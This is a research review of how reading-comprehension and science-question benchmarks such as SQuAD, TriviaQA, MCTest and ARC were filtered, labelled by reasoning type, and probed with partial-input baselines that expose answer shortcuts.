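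Defenders of filtering can answer that the remaining questions are hard for more than one model. BERT was used to filter HellaSwag but still got the highest score on it, while a system that had scored 59% on SWAG scored only 33.3% there. When Zellers and colleagues filtered with a smaller BERT instead, the larger one still reached only 63%. Le Bras and colleagues found that filtering SNLI with vectors from a much weaker network still brought RoBERTa down to 78.9%. They also had evidence that AFLite removed misleading patterns as well as easy examples. A model trained on the filtered SNLI data did better on several separate tests designed to expose shortcuts. On one, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%, even though it had trained on only a third of the data.

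These results covered models available at the time. Zellers and colleagues estimated that, unless methods improved, reaching human-level performance on HellaSwag would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics processor. Methods did improve, and Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) report in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* that Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, answered about 92% of the questions correctly. The filter had kept wrong endings that fooled BERT, but when they had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine the 10,042 validation questions, it found utterly implausible wrong options in 85.1% of them, including advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

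Zellers and colleagues had expected their test to become outdated. They proposed making a new version with the best available models each time, and considering the task solved only when this stopped working. That answers the complaint that filtered tests go out of date, but scores on successive versions are not comparable, and each version is still biased against the model used to filter it.

Other researchers have tried to filter questions with different models from the ones they test. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes factual questions selected with open-weight models and then used to evaluate proprietary ones. This should reduce the penalty that Phang and colleagues found for the model used as the filter, but it should not reduce the tendency to collect ambiguous questions.

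*Adversarial NLI* (2019) used both people and a model to produce hard examples. Paid workers wrote examples to fool the model, and other people checked that the answers were right. The test was meant to challenge "even [...] as yet undiscovered models and architectures". Phang and colleagues found that most models did no better than guessing on its later rounds, but the model the workers had tried to fool did markedly worse than guessing. They recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the scores of the model used to make it.

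*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to much harder questions. It collected 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of subjects, rejecting any that leading models answered correctly. Models did poorly on it at first, but later ones have scored much higher.

A question with a wrong answer key easily passes this kind of filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It approved 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the corrections. ARC's filters would also have concentrated faulty questions. The Challenge Set contains a third of ARC's questions, so if both programs were marked wrong on nearly every question with a wrong key, such questions would be almost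 three times as common there as in ARC as a whole. There were probably few to begin with, since the questions came from real exams, where pupils would have lost marks because of a wrong key.

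## How were the questions sorted into types, and how reliable is the sorting?

ARC's filters separated out the hard questions but didn't show what made them hard. Researchers usually study that by sorting questions into types, as all four papers did. A program can assign some labels, such as whether the answer is a date. Others require a person to judge what a reader has to do to find the answer, and people often disagree.

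### Six sets of labels

| Dataset | Labels | Who assigned them | Questions labelled | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | One sentence or several | The question writers | All 2,640 | "Why does Sally like walking in the woods?" (one sentence) |
| SQuAD, answers | Ten types, from dates to clauses | A program | The development set | "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" (common noun phrase: "Students") |
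| SQuAD, reasoning | Five | The researchers | 192 | "Which governing bodies have veto power?" (world knowledge) |
| TriviaQA, reasoning | Four of SQuAD's five, plus lists and tables | The researchers | 200 | "Name the Greek Mythological hero who killed the gorgon Medusa" (several sentences) |
| ARC, knowledge | Eight | The researchers | 100 | "What is the main function of the circulatory system?" (purpose) |
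| ARC, reasoning | Nine | The researchers | The same 100 | "Why can steam be used to cook food?" (explanation) |

To label the reasoning that SQuAD questions require, Rajpurkar and colleagues compared four questions from each of the 48 articles in the development set with the sentences that answered them. A question could have more than one label. Two labels concern vocabulary: either the passage uses a synonym, or the reader needs some knowledge of the world to connect the words. For example, one question is about which "governing bodies" have veto power, but the passage names the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union without calling them governing bodies. A third label is for questions whose grammatical structure differs from the passage's even after they are rephrased as statements. "Multiple sentence reasoning" covers pronouns that refer to an earlier sentence and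 facts that the reader has to combine. The last label, "ambiguous", is for questions that have no single answer or whose answer the researchers disputed.

Joshi and colleagues reused this scheme for TriviaQA, dropping "ambiguous" and adding a label for answers found in lists or tables. They labelled 100 questions from the Wikipedia part and 100 from the web part.

| Label | SQuAD | TriviaQA, Wikipedia | TriviaQA, web |
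|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 33.3% | 41% | 39% |
| World knowledge | 9.1% | 17% | 17% |
| Different sentence structure | 64.1% | 69% | 65% |
| Several sentences | 13.6% | 40% | 35% |

The last row was an important part of the case for TriviaQA. Joshi and colleagues wrote that over three times as many questions needed several sentences to answer in TriviaQA as in SQuAD. The ratio is 2.9, and with samples this small the true figure could be from about 2 to 4.5. They also concluded that TriviaQA's questions differ more from their texts in vocabulary and structure than SQuAD's do. The other three rows are weak evidence for this, since chance alone could explain each difference.

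Each team labelled its own dataset, and neither reported how often two people chose the same label. Min and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they checked 50 questions from each dataset. They found that 32% of the TriviaQA questions needed more than one sentence, compared with 8% for SQuAD. The documents did not answer another 12% of the TriviaQA questions. The 32% and 8% are both lower than the original teams' figures, but the gap between the datasets is still large. Part of the gap may come from the length of the texts. The TriviaQA documents had 488 sentences per question on average, compared with five in a SQuAD passage, so the relevant facts could be farther apart.

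### Are several-sentence questions harder?

If MCTest's marks measure difficulty, word matching should do worse on the questions that supposedly need several sentences. Richardson and colleagues reported the scores of their combined baseline separately for the two groups:

| Questions | One sentence | Several sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC160, test | 75.89% | 57.81% | 18.1 points |
| MC160, training and development | 68.11% | 67.44% | 0.7 points |
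| MC500, test | 57.35% | 56.10% | 1.3 points |
| MC500, training and development | 61.77% | 55.28% | 6.5 points |

The mark predicts difficulty, but much less well across all 2,640 questions than in the MC160 test set, shown in the first row. Overall, the baseline scored about 63% on the one-sentence group and 57.5% on the other group. The MC160 test set has only 240 questions, and the gap almost disappears in the other 400 questions from the same collection.

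One reason may be that the writers had different ideas of what counts as needing a sentence. In the turtle story, a reader can find what James did after ordering the fries in a single sentence, but needs the sentence before it to know when this happened and who "he" is.

MCTest's question writers marked more than half of their questions as needing more than one sentence to answer. For *Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sugawara, Kido and colleagues (2017) had annotators pick out the sentences needed to answer each of 100 questions from each of six datasets. The average for MCTest was 1.18 sentences, so no more than about 20 of its 100 questions can have needed a second sentence. The average for SQuAD was 1.04.

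### Answer types and sentence structure

A program's labels better predicted which SQuAD questions were hard for a model. Rajpurkar and colleagues' program separated numbers from other answers, then used grammar and name-recognition tools to divide the rest. The table shows how well the logistic regression baseline and people did on each type.

| Answer type | Share of answers | Model F1 | Human F1 |
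|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 8.9% | 72.1% | 93.9% |
| Other number | 10.9% | 62.5% | 92.9% |
| Person | 12.9% | 56.2% | 95.4% |
| Location | 4.4% | 55.4% | 94.1% |
| Other name | 15.3% | 52.2% | 92.6% |
| Common noun phrase | 31.8% | 46.5% | 88.3% |
| Adjective phrase | 3.9% | 37.9% | 86.8% |
| Verb phrase | 5.5% | 31.2% | 82.4% |
| Clause | 3.7% | 34.3% | 84.5% |
| Other | 2.7% | 34.8% | 86.1% |

The model's scores vary by 41 points, while human scores vary by only 13. Dates and numbers are easy for the model because a passage usually contains few of them and most are a single word. People, like the model, score lowest on verb phrases and clauses, probably more because it is harder to agree on where a long answer begins and ends than because they misunderstand.

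Rajpurkar and colleagues also measured how much the structure of a question differs from that of the sentence that answers it. They called this syntactic divergence. It relies on a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation, such as subject or object. In one of their examples, the question is "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" and the passage says "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak". The calculation goes like this:

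1. Find a word that occurs in both, such as "Wittenberg".
2. In the question, follow the links from that word to the question word. "Wittenberg" is a modifier of "went", whose subject is "who".
3. In the passage, follow the links from the same word to the answer. "Wittenberg" is a modifier of "thronged", whose subject is "students".
4. Ignoring the words themselves, count the relations to delete or insert to turn one path into the other. This number is the edit distance.
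5. Do the same for every other shared word and keep the smallest distance.

Both paths consist of a modifier and a subject, so the divergence is 0, even though "went" and "thronged" are different words. If the passage had said "Luther's sermons drew students to Wittenberg", "students" would be the object of the verb. Turning one path into the other would then take one deletion and one insertion, for a divergence of 2. Another example in the paper, about how the high school movement affected the number of skilled workers, has a divergence of 6.

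The model's F1 fell as divergence rose, while people did about equally well at every level. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested that the size of such a fall could show whether a system was generalising in the right way. But their own model's fall was partly due to its design. Paths in the dependency tree were among its most important features (its F1 dropped from 51.0% to 46.4% without them), and a model that relies on familiar paths will do worse when the paths differ. A system without such features might do better on the same questions.

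### Ten people label ARC

ARC's categories were meant to describe reasoning more directly. Clark and colleagues gave an example of each category but no definitions, and they warned that the category sizes were approximate because someone had to judge each question's main challenge.

Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, wrote definitions of the types and tested whether people could apply them. They dropped one knowledge type, "structure", as too rare. The remaining seven were definitions, basic facts, causes and processes, purposes, calculation, experiments and physical models. Ten annotators from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and IBM labelled Challenge questions, and 192 questions received labels from at least three people. Annotators could give a question several labels, which they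 ranked by importance.

They had to label knowledge by imagining an ideal source and saying what a person would need from it, and label reasoning by imagining a competent student with access to Wikipedia. The table summarises each reasoning label's definition and gives the number of questions that received it.

| Reasoning label | What the question requires | Chosen by anyone | By a majority | By everyone |
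|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Drawing the answer from a single fact | 80 | 22 | 4 |
| Question logic | Using the options, without which the question makes no sense | 78 | 33 | 2 |
| Linguistic matching | Matching the question to a text that puts it differently | 66 | 31 | 8 |
| Hypothetical | Applying general facts to an imagined situation | 62 | 21 | 6 |
| Comparison | Comparing things in some respect | 46 | 13 | 3 |
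| Multihop | Combining at least two facts | 45 | 6 | 0 |
| Physical model | Picturing how things relate in space or move | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Algebraic | Calculating | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Analogy | Recognising a stated analogy | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The annotators all agreed on the main reasoning label for 27 of the 192 questions and on the main knowledge label for 64. The most common knowledge label was "basic facts", which a majority chose for 69 questions. The clearest was probably "experiments", which at least one annotator chose for 35 questions and all of them chose for 13 of those.

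Some agreement will occur by chance, especially when one label is very common. Boratko and colleagues therefore also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The paper reports 0.342 for knowledge and −0.683 for reasoning, and concludes that the annotators agreed no better than chance on reasoning.

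The negative figure is almost certainly a mistake. Agreement here means the share of annotator pairs who chose the same main label. If three people labelled each question, a unanimous choice gives three matching pairs out of three, and a two-to-one majority gives one out of three. A majority agreed on the knowledge label for 158 questions, 64 of them unanimously, and on the reasoning label for 138, 27 of them unanimously. With chance agreement estimated from how often each label came first, this gives:

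knowledge: observed (64 + 94/3) / 192 = 0.497, chance 0.235, kappa 0.34

reasoning: observed (27 + 111/3) / 192 = 0.333, chance 0.186, kappa 0.18

The first result matches the published one. The second is poor but better than chance. Even if no two annotators had agreed about reasoning, kappa could not have fallen below about −0.23.

Much of the disagreement comes from the task, because the reasoning a question needs depends on which facts the reader has. One question asks how giant redwoods change energy from one form to another. If the reader finds a sentence saying that trees turn solar energy into chemical energy, the question needs only linguistic matching. If the sentence is about plants, the reader also has to know that trees are plants, and the question becomes multihop. Annotators were told to give any other suitable label precedence over these two, which helps explain why they never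 agreed unanimously on "multihop", the label closest to what ARC was supposed to test.

The labels did not predict which Challenge questions were easier for machines, either. Boratko and colleagues tested six systems, and none did significantly better on any type. But the systems scored between 18.2% and 26.5% on the whole sample, about as well as guessing or worse, so there was little difference in difficulty to predict. Some types also had very few questions. BiDAF's best result on a type with more than one question, 47.0% on comparisons, comes from just 11.

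### When people chose the sentences

The same annotators could search the ARC Corpus while they worked. The standard search used the question's last sentence and an answer option and often returned irrelevant text, so the annotators wrote their own queries and marked the sentences that helped.

Boratko and colleagues then tested DrQA on 47 questions, choosing the answer option closest to the text span it returned, as Clark and colleagues had done with BiDAF. DrQA answered 7 questions correctly when given sentences from the standard search and 27 when given sentences that people had chosen, a gain of 42 percentage points.

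So the corpus did contain useful sentences for many Challenge questions, and a system built for ordinary reading comprehension could use them. This supports the suspicion that ARC's first baselines scored near chance as much because of bad searches as because of bad reading. But the gain is somewhat exaggerated, because 7 out of 47 is below the 12 or so that guessing would get. The standard search misled the system on these questions, much as it had misled ARC's own retrieval solver.

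The questions may still require reasoning despite this result. Annotators could check the correct answer, and they had to work out which facts would lead to it. One of them searched for "metals are solid at room temperatures", which requires knowing that this fact matters. In such cases, the annotator had already done part of the reasoning for DrQA. Even with this help, DrQA got 20 of the 47 questions wrong.

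### Topics and skills

People agree more readily on a question's topic. In *Multi-class Hierarchical Question Classification for Multiple Choice Science Exams* (2019), Xu, Jansen and colleagues sorted all 7,787 ARC questions by topic, from nine broad subjects down to 406 narrow ones. Two annotators labelled every question independently. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement (kappa) was 0.85 for the broad subjects and 0.58 for the narrow ones. About 35% of the questions were on life science and 22% on Earth science.

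These labels also improved the accuracy of a question-answering system. On a question about how a golf ball's properties would change on the Moon, the system wrongly chose density, but it correctly chose weight when given the topic of gravitational pull. Across the test, topics predicted by another model raised the system's accuracy by 1.7 points, and perfectly accurate topics could have raised it by up to 10 points.

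But a topic reveals little about how to reach an answer. In *Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension*, Sugawara, Yokono and Aizawa (2017) listed ten skills that reading might require, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or understanding causes. Suppose a story says that John was annoyed because his sister, Sylvia, ate his cake. To answer why he was annoyed, a reader only needs to follow the cause. If the question uses "irritated", the reader also has to know that it means "annoyed". If the answer names Sylvia, the reader also has to connect her with "his sister".

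Two annotators applied this scheme to 320 MCTest questions, and the researchers compared the number of skills with the scores of several systems:

| Skills needed | Questions | Word-matching baseline of 2013 | Improved matching of Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 57.6% | 72.7% |
| 1 | 91 | 52.7% | 67.6% |
| 2 | 91 | 51.6% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 76 | 47.4% | 67.1% |
| 4 | 26 | 46.2% | 52.2% |
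| 5 | 3 | 33.3% | 41.7% |

The apparent steady fall in scores could be due to chance. A straight line fitted to the baseline's scores drops by about three points for each additional skill, with a margin of error of almost five points, and the last row has only three questions.

Sugawara, Kido and colleagues nevertheless measured difficulty by the number of skills a question required when they compared six datasets using a revised list of 13 skills. MCTest questions required 1.56 skills on average and SQuAD questions 1.28. By a standard readability formula, SQuAD's passages required almost 15 years of schooling and MCTest's fewer than four. Hard texts can therefore have easy questions. For example, one SQuAD passage explains that baptised members are people baptised as children who have not yet professed their own faith, and the question repeats this definition nearly word for word.

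The two skill studies also show how much the labels depend on who assigns them. The first found that 27.5% of MCTest questions required understanding relations in space or time, while the second, using the same definition of that skill, found 9%. Both drew on MCTest's development questions, and the difference is much too large to be due to sampling. Yet each study reported high agreement among its own annotators, with 85.0% on 32 questions in the first and 90.1% on 62 in the second. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* describes such classifications as "often subjective and changeable".

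Sugawara, Yokono and Aizawa also reported that only 3.4% of their labels conflicted with the marks of MCTest's writers. But they counted a conflict only when the writers had marked a question as needing several sentences and their own labels gave it none of the skills for linking sentences. Most questions were labelled with at least one such skill, so few could have conflicted in this way.

### How a person would do it

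A more basic problem than disagreement among annotators is that the reasoning labels describe how a person would reach the answer, and a program may reach it differently. Word matching was enough to answer more than half of MCTest's several-sentence questions, and picking the nearest date was enough to answer the SQuAD question about St. Kazimierz Church. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019), which sorts 12 skills into reading and reasoning, says it is difficult to determine whether answering a question requires the reasoning skills. The annotators in the study of six datasets saw the correct answer along with the question, so their labels also leave out the work of finding it.

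Unreliable labels matter a great deal when researchers take a correct answer to a "multihop" question as evidence that a model combined several facts, but less when the labels only describe a dataset's contents.

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020), Jesse Dunietz and colleagues at the company Elemental Cognition argue that test designers should first decide what a reader ought to understand, but tend to start with question types they expect to be difficult. For short stories, they propose a "template of understanding", which lists the minimum that a reader's mental model of a story should contain. Designers can then write questions to cover all of it, including the easy parts. For the turtle story, they might ask why James's aunt was waiting in his room, whether or not the question was hard for current systems. A template makes it clearer what a test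 has left out, but a model could still answer some of its questions by a shortcut.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) sorts questions by what is enough to answer them. It uses "comprehension" for producing correct answers from learned associations, without an explicit step-by-step search, which is close to what critics of the earlier datasets called a shortcut. One of its examples asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and the options include "populated areas". You can't tell from the question alone whether a particular model used associations or worked through the steps. Finding out takes an experiment, such as hiding the part of the passage that a person would need.

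## How well can a model score when part of the question or passage is hidden?

If people need both the question and the passage to find an answer, a model that receives only one of them should do no better than guessing. To test this with a partial-input baseline, researchers remove the same part of every item, usually train a new model on what is left, and measure how many test items the model still gets right. A high score means the remaining text contains clues to the answers.

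### Clues in the second sentence

SNLI, the set of sentence pairs that ARC's creators used to pick a strong baseline, contains many such clues. Online workers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, the three sentences say that there are at least three people on a loading dock, that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and that she is not taking money for any of them. A model is given the caption and one of the sentences, and classifies the sentence as one of the three kinds.

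In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It labelled 67.0% of the test sentences correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. It scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two MNLI test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

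They called the patterns behind these scores annotation artefacts, meaning patterns left by the way a dataset was made. The bamboo sentences show how these patterns arise. Workers often wrote a true sentence by making the caption vaguer, a possible one by adding a reason, and a false one by adding a negation. "Sleeping" was also a sign of a false sentence because it contradicts almost any activity, and so was "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have contributed, since their example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became typical of true sentences.

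None of this makes any single pair wrong, so someone checking the pairs one at a time would not notice a problem. Deleting the easy pairs doesn't fix it, because removing all the false sentences containing "no" would make the word a sign that a sentence was not false.

Gururangan and colleagues also divided the test pairs into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three networks that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such networks rely heavily on artefacts. But a network that followed only the classifier's clues would have scored close to zero on the second group, so the best network must have used the captions much of the time.

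### SQuAD with half the input missing

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the same idea to reading tests. To hide the questions, they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. To hide the passages, they replaced them with random words and inserted the possible answers at random positions. For SQuAD, they inserted the answers to all the relevant questions, so the network still had something to copy.

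| Test | Network | Everything | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | QANet | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |
| CNN | Gated-Attention Reader | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Children's Book Test, names | Gated-Attention Reader | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Gated-Attention Reader | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
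| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |

Hill and colleagues made the Children's Book Test, a fill-in-the-blank test, from children's stories. Each passage is 20 consecutive sentences, and the question is the next sentence with one word missing and ten words to choose from. A memory network did slightly better on verbs and prepositions without the story, presumably because the question usually shows which ones fit. When a version of this network read only the last of the 20 sentences, its accuracy rose from 34.1% to 37.9% on prepositions and hardly changed on names.

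By comparison, QANet's exact-match score on SQuAD fell from 70.7% to 0.6% when it was given only the question. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" task. The span format partly explains the low score, because guessing scores almost nothing on spans, compared with 10% on the Children's Book Test.

They did not test MCTest, TriviaQA or ARC. The closed-book experiments on TriviaQA also hide the text, but a model can do well on them by knowing the facts, even if the wording of the questions contains no pattern to exploit. A partial-input score therefore has to be interpreted differently when the model has learned a lot about the world.

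### The first two words of a question

Other researchers removed less. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, and the passage contains only one date, November 2014. A network that receives just the word "When" can answer it. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, looked for such questions in 12 datasets, including all four in this report. They called a question hard if it met both of these conditions:

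- a network scored zero on it after reading only the first two words of the question;
- the answer was not in the sentence that shared the most words with the question.

The experiments used BiDAF for SQuAD and TriviaQA, scored by F1, and the Gated-Attention Reader for the multiple-choice tests, scored by accuracy. The TriviaQA questions come from the verified Wikipedia subset.

| Dataset | All questions | First two words only | Share of hard questions | Score on hard questions |
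|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2% | 25.0% | 15.7% | 45.2% |
| TriviaQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 59.8% | 32.5% |
| MCTest | 34.3% | 33.9% | 62.4% | 4.3% |
| ARC, Easy | 43.9% | 37.0% | 53.9% | 20.6% |
| ARC, Challenge | 30.1% | 29.0% | 66.4% | 15.6% |

SQuAD had by far the smallest share of hard questions among the four. The answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question for 76.3% of SQuAD questions, compared with 20.5% for TriviaQA. Knowing the type of answer helped little without the question's other words. BiDAF scored 14.9% when it read only the first word of each question, about what QANet scored without any question, and 44.6% when it read four words.

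The low scores on hard questions are partly a result of how the researchers chose them, since a network that fails with the first two words of a question will often fail with all of them. On MCTest, the Gated-Attention Reader scored 4.3% on the hard questions, close to the zero it would have scored if it had ignored everything after the second word. It also did much worse on the whole test than the word-matching programs of 2013, so these results are better evidence about that network, which was trained on very few questions, than about MCTest.

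Some hard questions could not be answered from the supplied text. Sugawara and colleagues read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset without knowing which were which. The text was not enough to answer 10 of the 60 TriviaQA questions and 24 of the 60 ARC Challenge questions. For ARC, the researchers had supplied about eight sentences of science text per question. All the SQuAD questions were answerable, and the split between easy and hard worked roughly as intended, since matching words was enough for 59% of the valid easy questions and 22% of the valid hard ones.

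### Scrambled passages

*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, by a group that also included Sugawara and Inui, used a stronger model, BERT, and damaged the text in more ways. The researchers reasoned that if even one model still answers a question after they remove what a skill depends on, the question does not require that skill. A model's failure does not show that the question requires the skill, because a different model might have succeeded. The study did not include TriviaQA.

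| What the model received | SQuAD (F1) | MCTest | ARC, Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 91.5% | 87.8% | 52.7% |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3% | 82.5% | 50.3% |
| Passage without function words such as "the" and "of" | 80.7% | 80.3% | 48.0% |
| Only the sentence most like the question | 68.5% | 50.3% | 43.6% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1% | 70.6% | 46.4% |
| Codes in place of all words | 61.2% | 25.3% | 29.2% |
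| Words shuffled across the whole passage | 35.9% | 47.2% | 47.4% |
| No question | 12.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| No passage | – | 32.5% | 40.3% |
| Answer options only | – | 35.3% | 29.9% |

Sentence order made almost no difference on SQuAD, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that one sentence usually contains everything a reader needs. Word order mattered more, but the 62.1% score underestimates how well a model can do without it, because BERT had trained on normal text. After training on sentences with shuffled words, it scored 82.4%. The shuffling also left some words in their original order, because the researchers kept the answer in one piece by cutting each SQuAD sentence into chunks as long as the answer and shuffling the chunks.

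For the row with codes, the researchers replaced each word with a label for its part of speech and a number, so that "Virgin Mary" became "noun7 noun8" in both the passage and the question. BERT, trained on this text, still scored 61.2% on SQuAD. The codes showed which words the passage and question shared and which words were nouns or numbers, but not what any of them meant. On the two multiple-choice tests, the same change lowered BERT's scores to about the level of guessing.

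On MCTest, BERT chose the right option 61.6% of the time without seeing the question. One reason may be that the right answer was sometimes the only option that appeared in the story, which the rule for MC500 was meant to prevent. But the study combines MC500 with the older MC160, so it does not show how well the rule worked. When BERT saw only the options, it scored 35.3% on 320 MCTest questions, too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck. On about 300 ARC questions, it scored 29.9% with only the options, which is only just too high to be luck.

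For SQuAD, the researchers took 20 questions that BERT answered correctly on normal text and checked whether people could answer them from the damaged versions. People could answer all 20 without the function words, 14 with the words shuffled within sentences and 14 with codes. This suggests that many of these questions are easy enough for a person to answer without paying attention to grammar. But with the whole passage shuffled, people could answer only 8 of the 20, while BERT scored 53.3% on them. In such cases, the model may have been using patterns that people don't notice.

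### First sentences and familiar writers

Another possible clue in SQuAD is the position of the answer. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, found that 28,263 of the 87,599 training answers (32%) were in the first sentence of the passage, although passages average about five sentences. When they trained BERT only on those questions, it scored 85.8% F1 on development questions with the answer in the first sentence, 12.1% on the rest, and 37.5% overall. BERT trained on the same number of randomly chosen training questions scored 85.1% overall.

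They then tried to stop the model from learning about position. During training, they combined its probability for each word, p(i), with b(i), a value based on how often answers occur in that sentence of the passage:

combined(i) ∝ p(i) × b(i)^g

The model adjusts g for each question. Because b already accounts for the answer being in the first sentence, the model gains little by learning that pattern and has to learn from the words instead. For the test, the researchers drop b and use only p. The method raised the overall score of the badly trained BERT from 37.5% to 81.6%.

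However, the answer's position had little effect on BERT's ordinary SQuAD score. After training on all the questions, BERT scored 88.7% when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.6% when it was elsewhere, and the correction hardly changed either figure. A third of the answers were in the first sentence, but that was evidently not enough to make the model look only there. The experiment does show that a model trained on more lopsided data could quickly go wrong.

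A dataset can also preserve the habits of the people who wrote it. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined datasets in which a few workers wrote most of the examples. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. BERT could often identify the most productive writers from their questions alone, and adding each writer's identity to the input raised its OpenBookQA accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%.

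Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions by people whose work it had not seen in training. For five groups of less productive OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. Results on CommonsenseQA and MNLI were mixed, and some groups' questions were easier than average. To separate the effect of a writer's habits from the difficulty of the questions, the researchers moved some of a productive writer's questions into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would not happen if the questions were just hard. On MNLI, which had 380 writers and far more examples, accuracy barely changed.

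They recommend that different people write the training and test questions. They did not study any of the four datasets in this report, but SQuAD's creators divided it by article, so the same worker could have written questions in both parts.

### ARC without the questions

Some language models do better than guessing on ARC without seeing the questions, even though the questions come from professional test writers, who might be expected to leave fewer accidental clues. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open language models on ARC's Challenge Set, MMLU (a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag, giving them only the answer options. The models had not trained on the task, but the prompt included solved examples, 25 in most of the ARC tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they did significantly better than always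 choosing the letter that was most often correct.

When the researchers trained T5, a smaller model, on the options alone, it scored 72.1% on HellaSwag, where a program had written the wrong endings, but stayed close to the baseline on ARC. So ARC's options probably contain few simple patterns of wording that give away the answer, and the larger models must have got their advantage from what they already knew.

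The models might have memorised ARC, which has been public since 2018. To check, Balepur and colleagues gave them the questions with all four options blank, or with the right answer as every option, and asked for the letter. The models rarely beat the baseline, so they had not memorised the letters. This check would not detect a model that remembered the text of an answer but not its letter.

The models may also have inferred the question from the options. When the researchers asked Llama 2 to write a question for each set of options and then answer that question, it did about as well as when it chose an option directly. They examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 chose the right answer and wrote a question that made sense. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the original. In one case, the original question described logging companies that do not replant trees and asked how this might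 affect people who need boards. Llama 2's version asked what happens when demand for lumber is high and the supply of trees is low.

Newer models do this better. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 ARC questions. All scored well above chance when shown only the options, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right. The researchers also read the explanations that three of the models wrote while choosing. When a model guessed the hidden question and chose the correct answer, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Models also ruled out options that were false in themselves, such as a food chain in which rabbits eat mice.

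Some of the models' methods were much worse. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, explaining that the other items belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle. A model's written explanation may not show how it reached its answer, but these explanations passed several checks, and the result of the replacement supports this one.

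A good score on the answer options alone does not always mean the questions are bad. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counted a question as having a shortcut only if strong models could answer it from the options alone but could not reconstruct the question. In its audit of 12 benchmarks, including ARC, flaws in general were more common in questions written by online workers or programs than in questions from exams.

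### What a high or low score proves

A successful partial-input baseline shows that the visible text contains a clue to the answer, but a model that sees everything may not use that clue. A model that can't see the question has to rely on the options. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this with sentence pairs that a model could label from the second sentence alone. The researchers edited the first sentence so that the correct label changed. Models that saw both sentences were able to predict the new label, even though the second sentence still contained the clue to the old one.

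*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions. It ranked language models on ordinary questions and on a second set designed so that clues in the options would not help, and concluded that the models' ranks were not mainly due to such clues. The newer models also did far better on ARC with the questions than without them, which suggests the same. But *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) found that how much models ignore part of their input depends on the task and the data.

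To find out whether a particular model uses a clue, researchers have to change the clue and see whether the answer changes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this test to models that judge where an AI agent made a mistake. It moves a clue to another place in the record but leaves the mistake where it was, so only the clue can account for a different answer.

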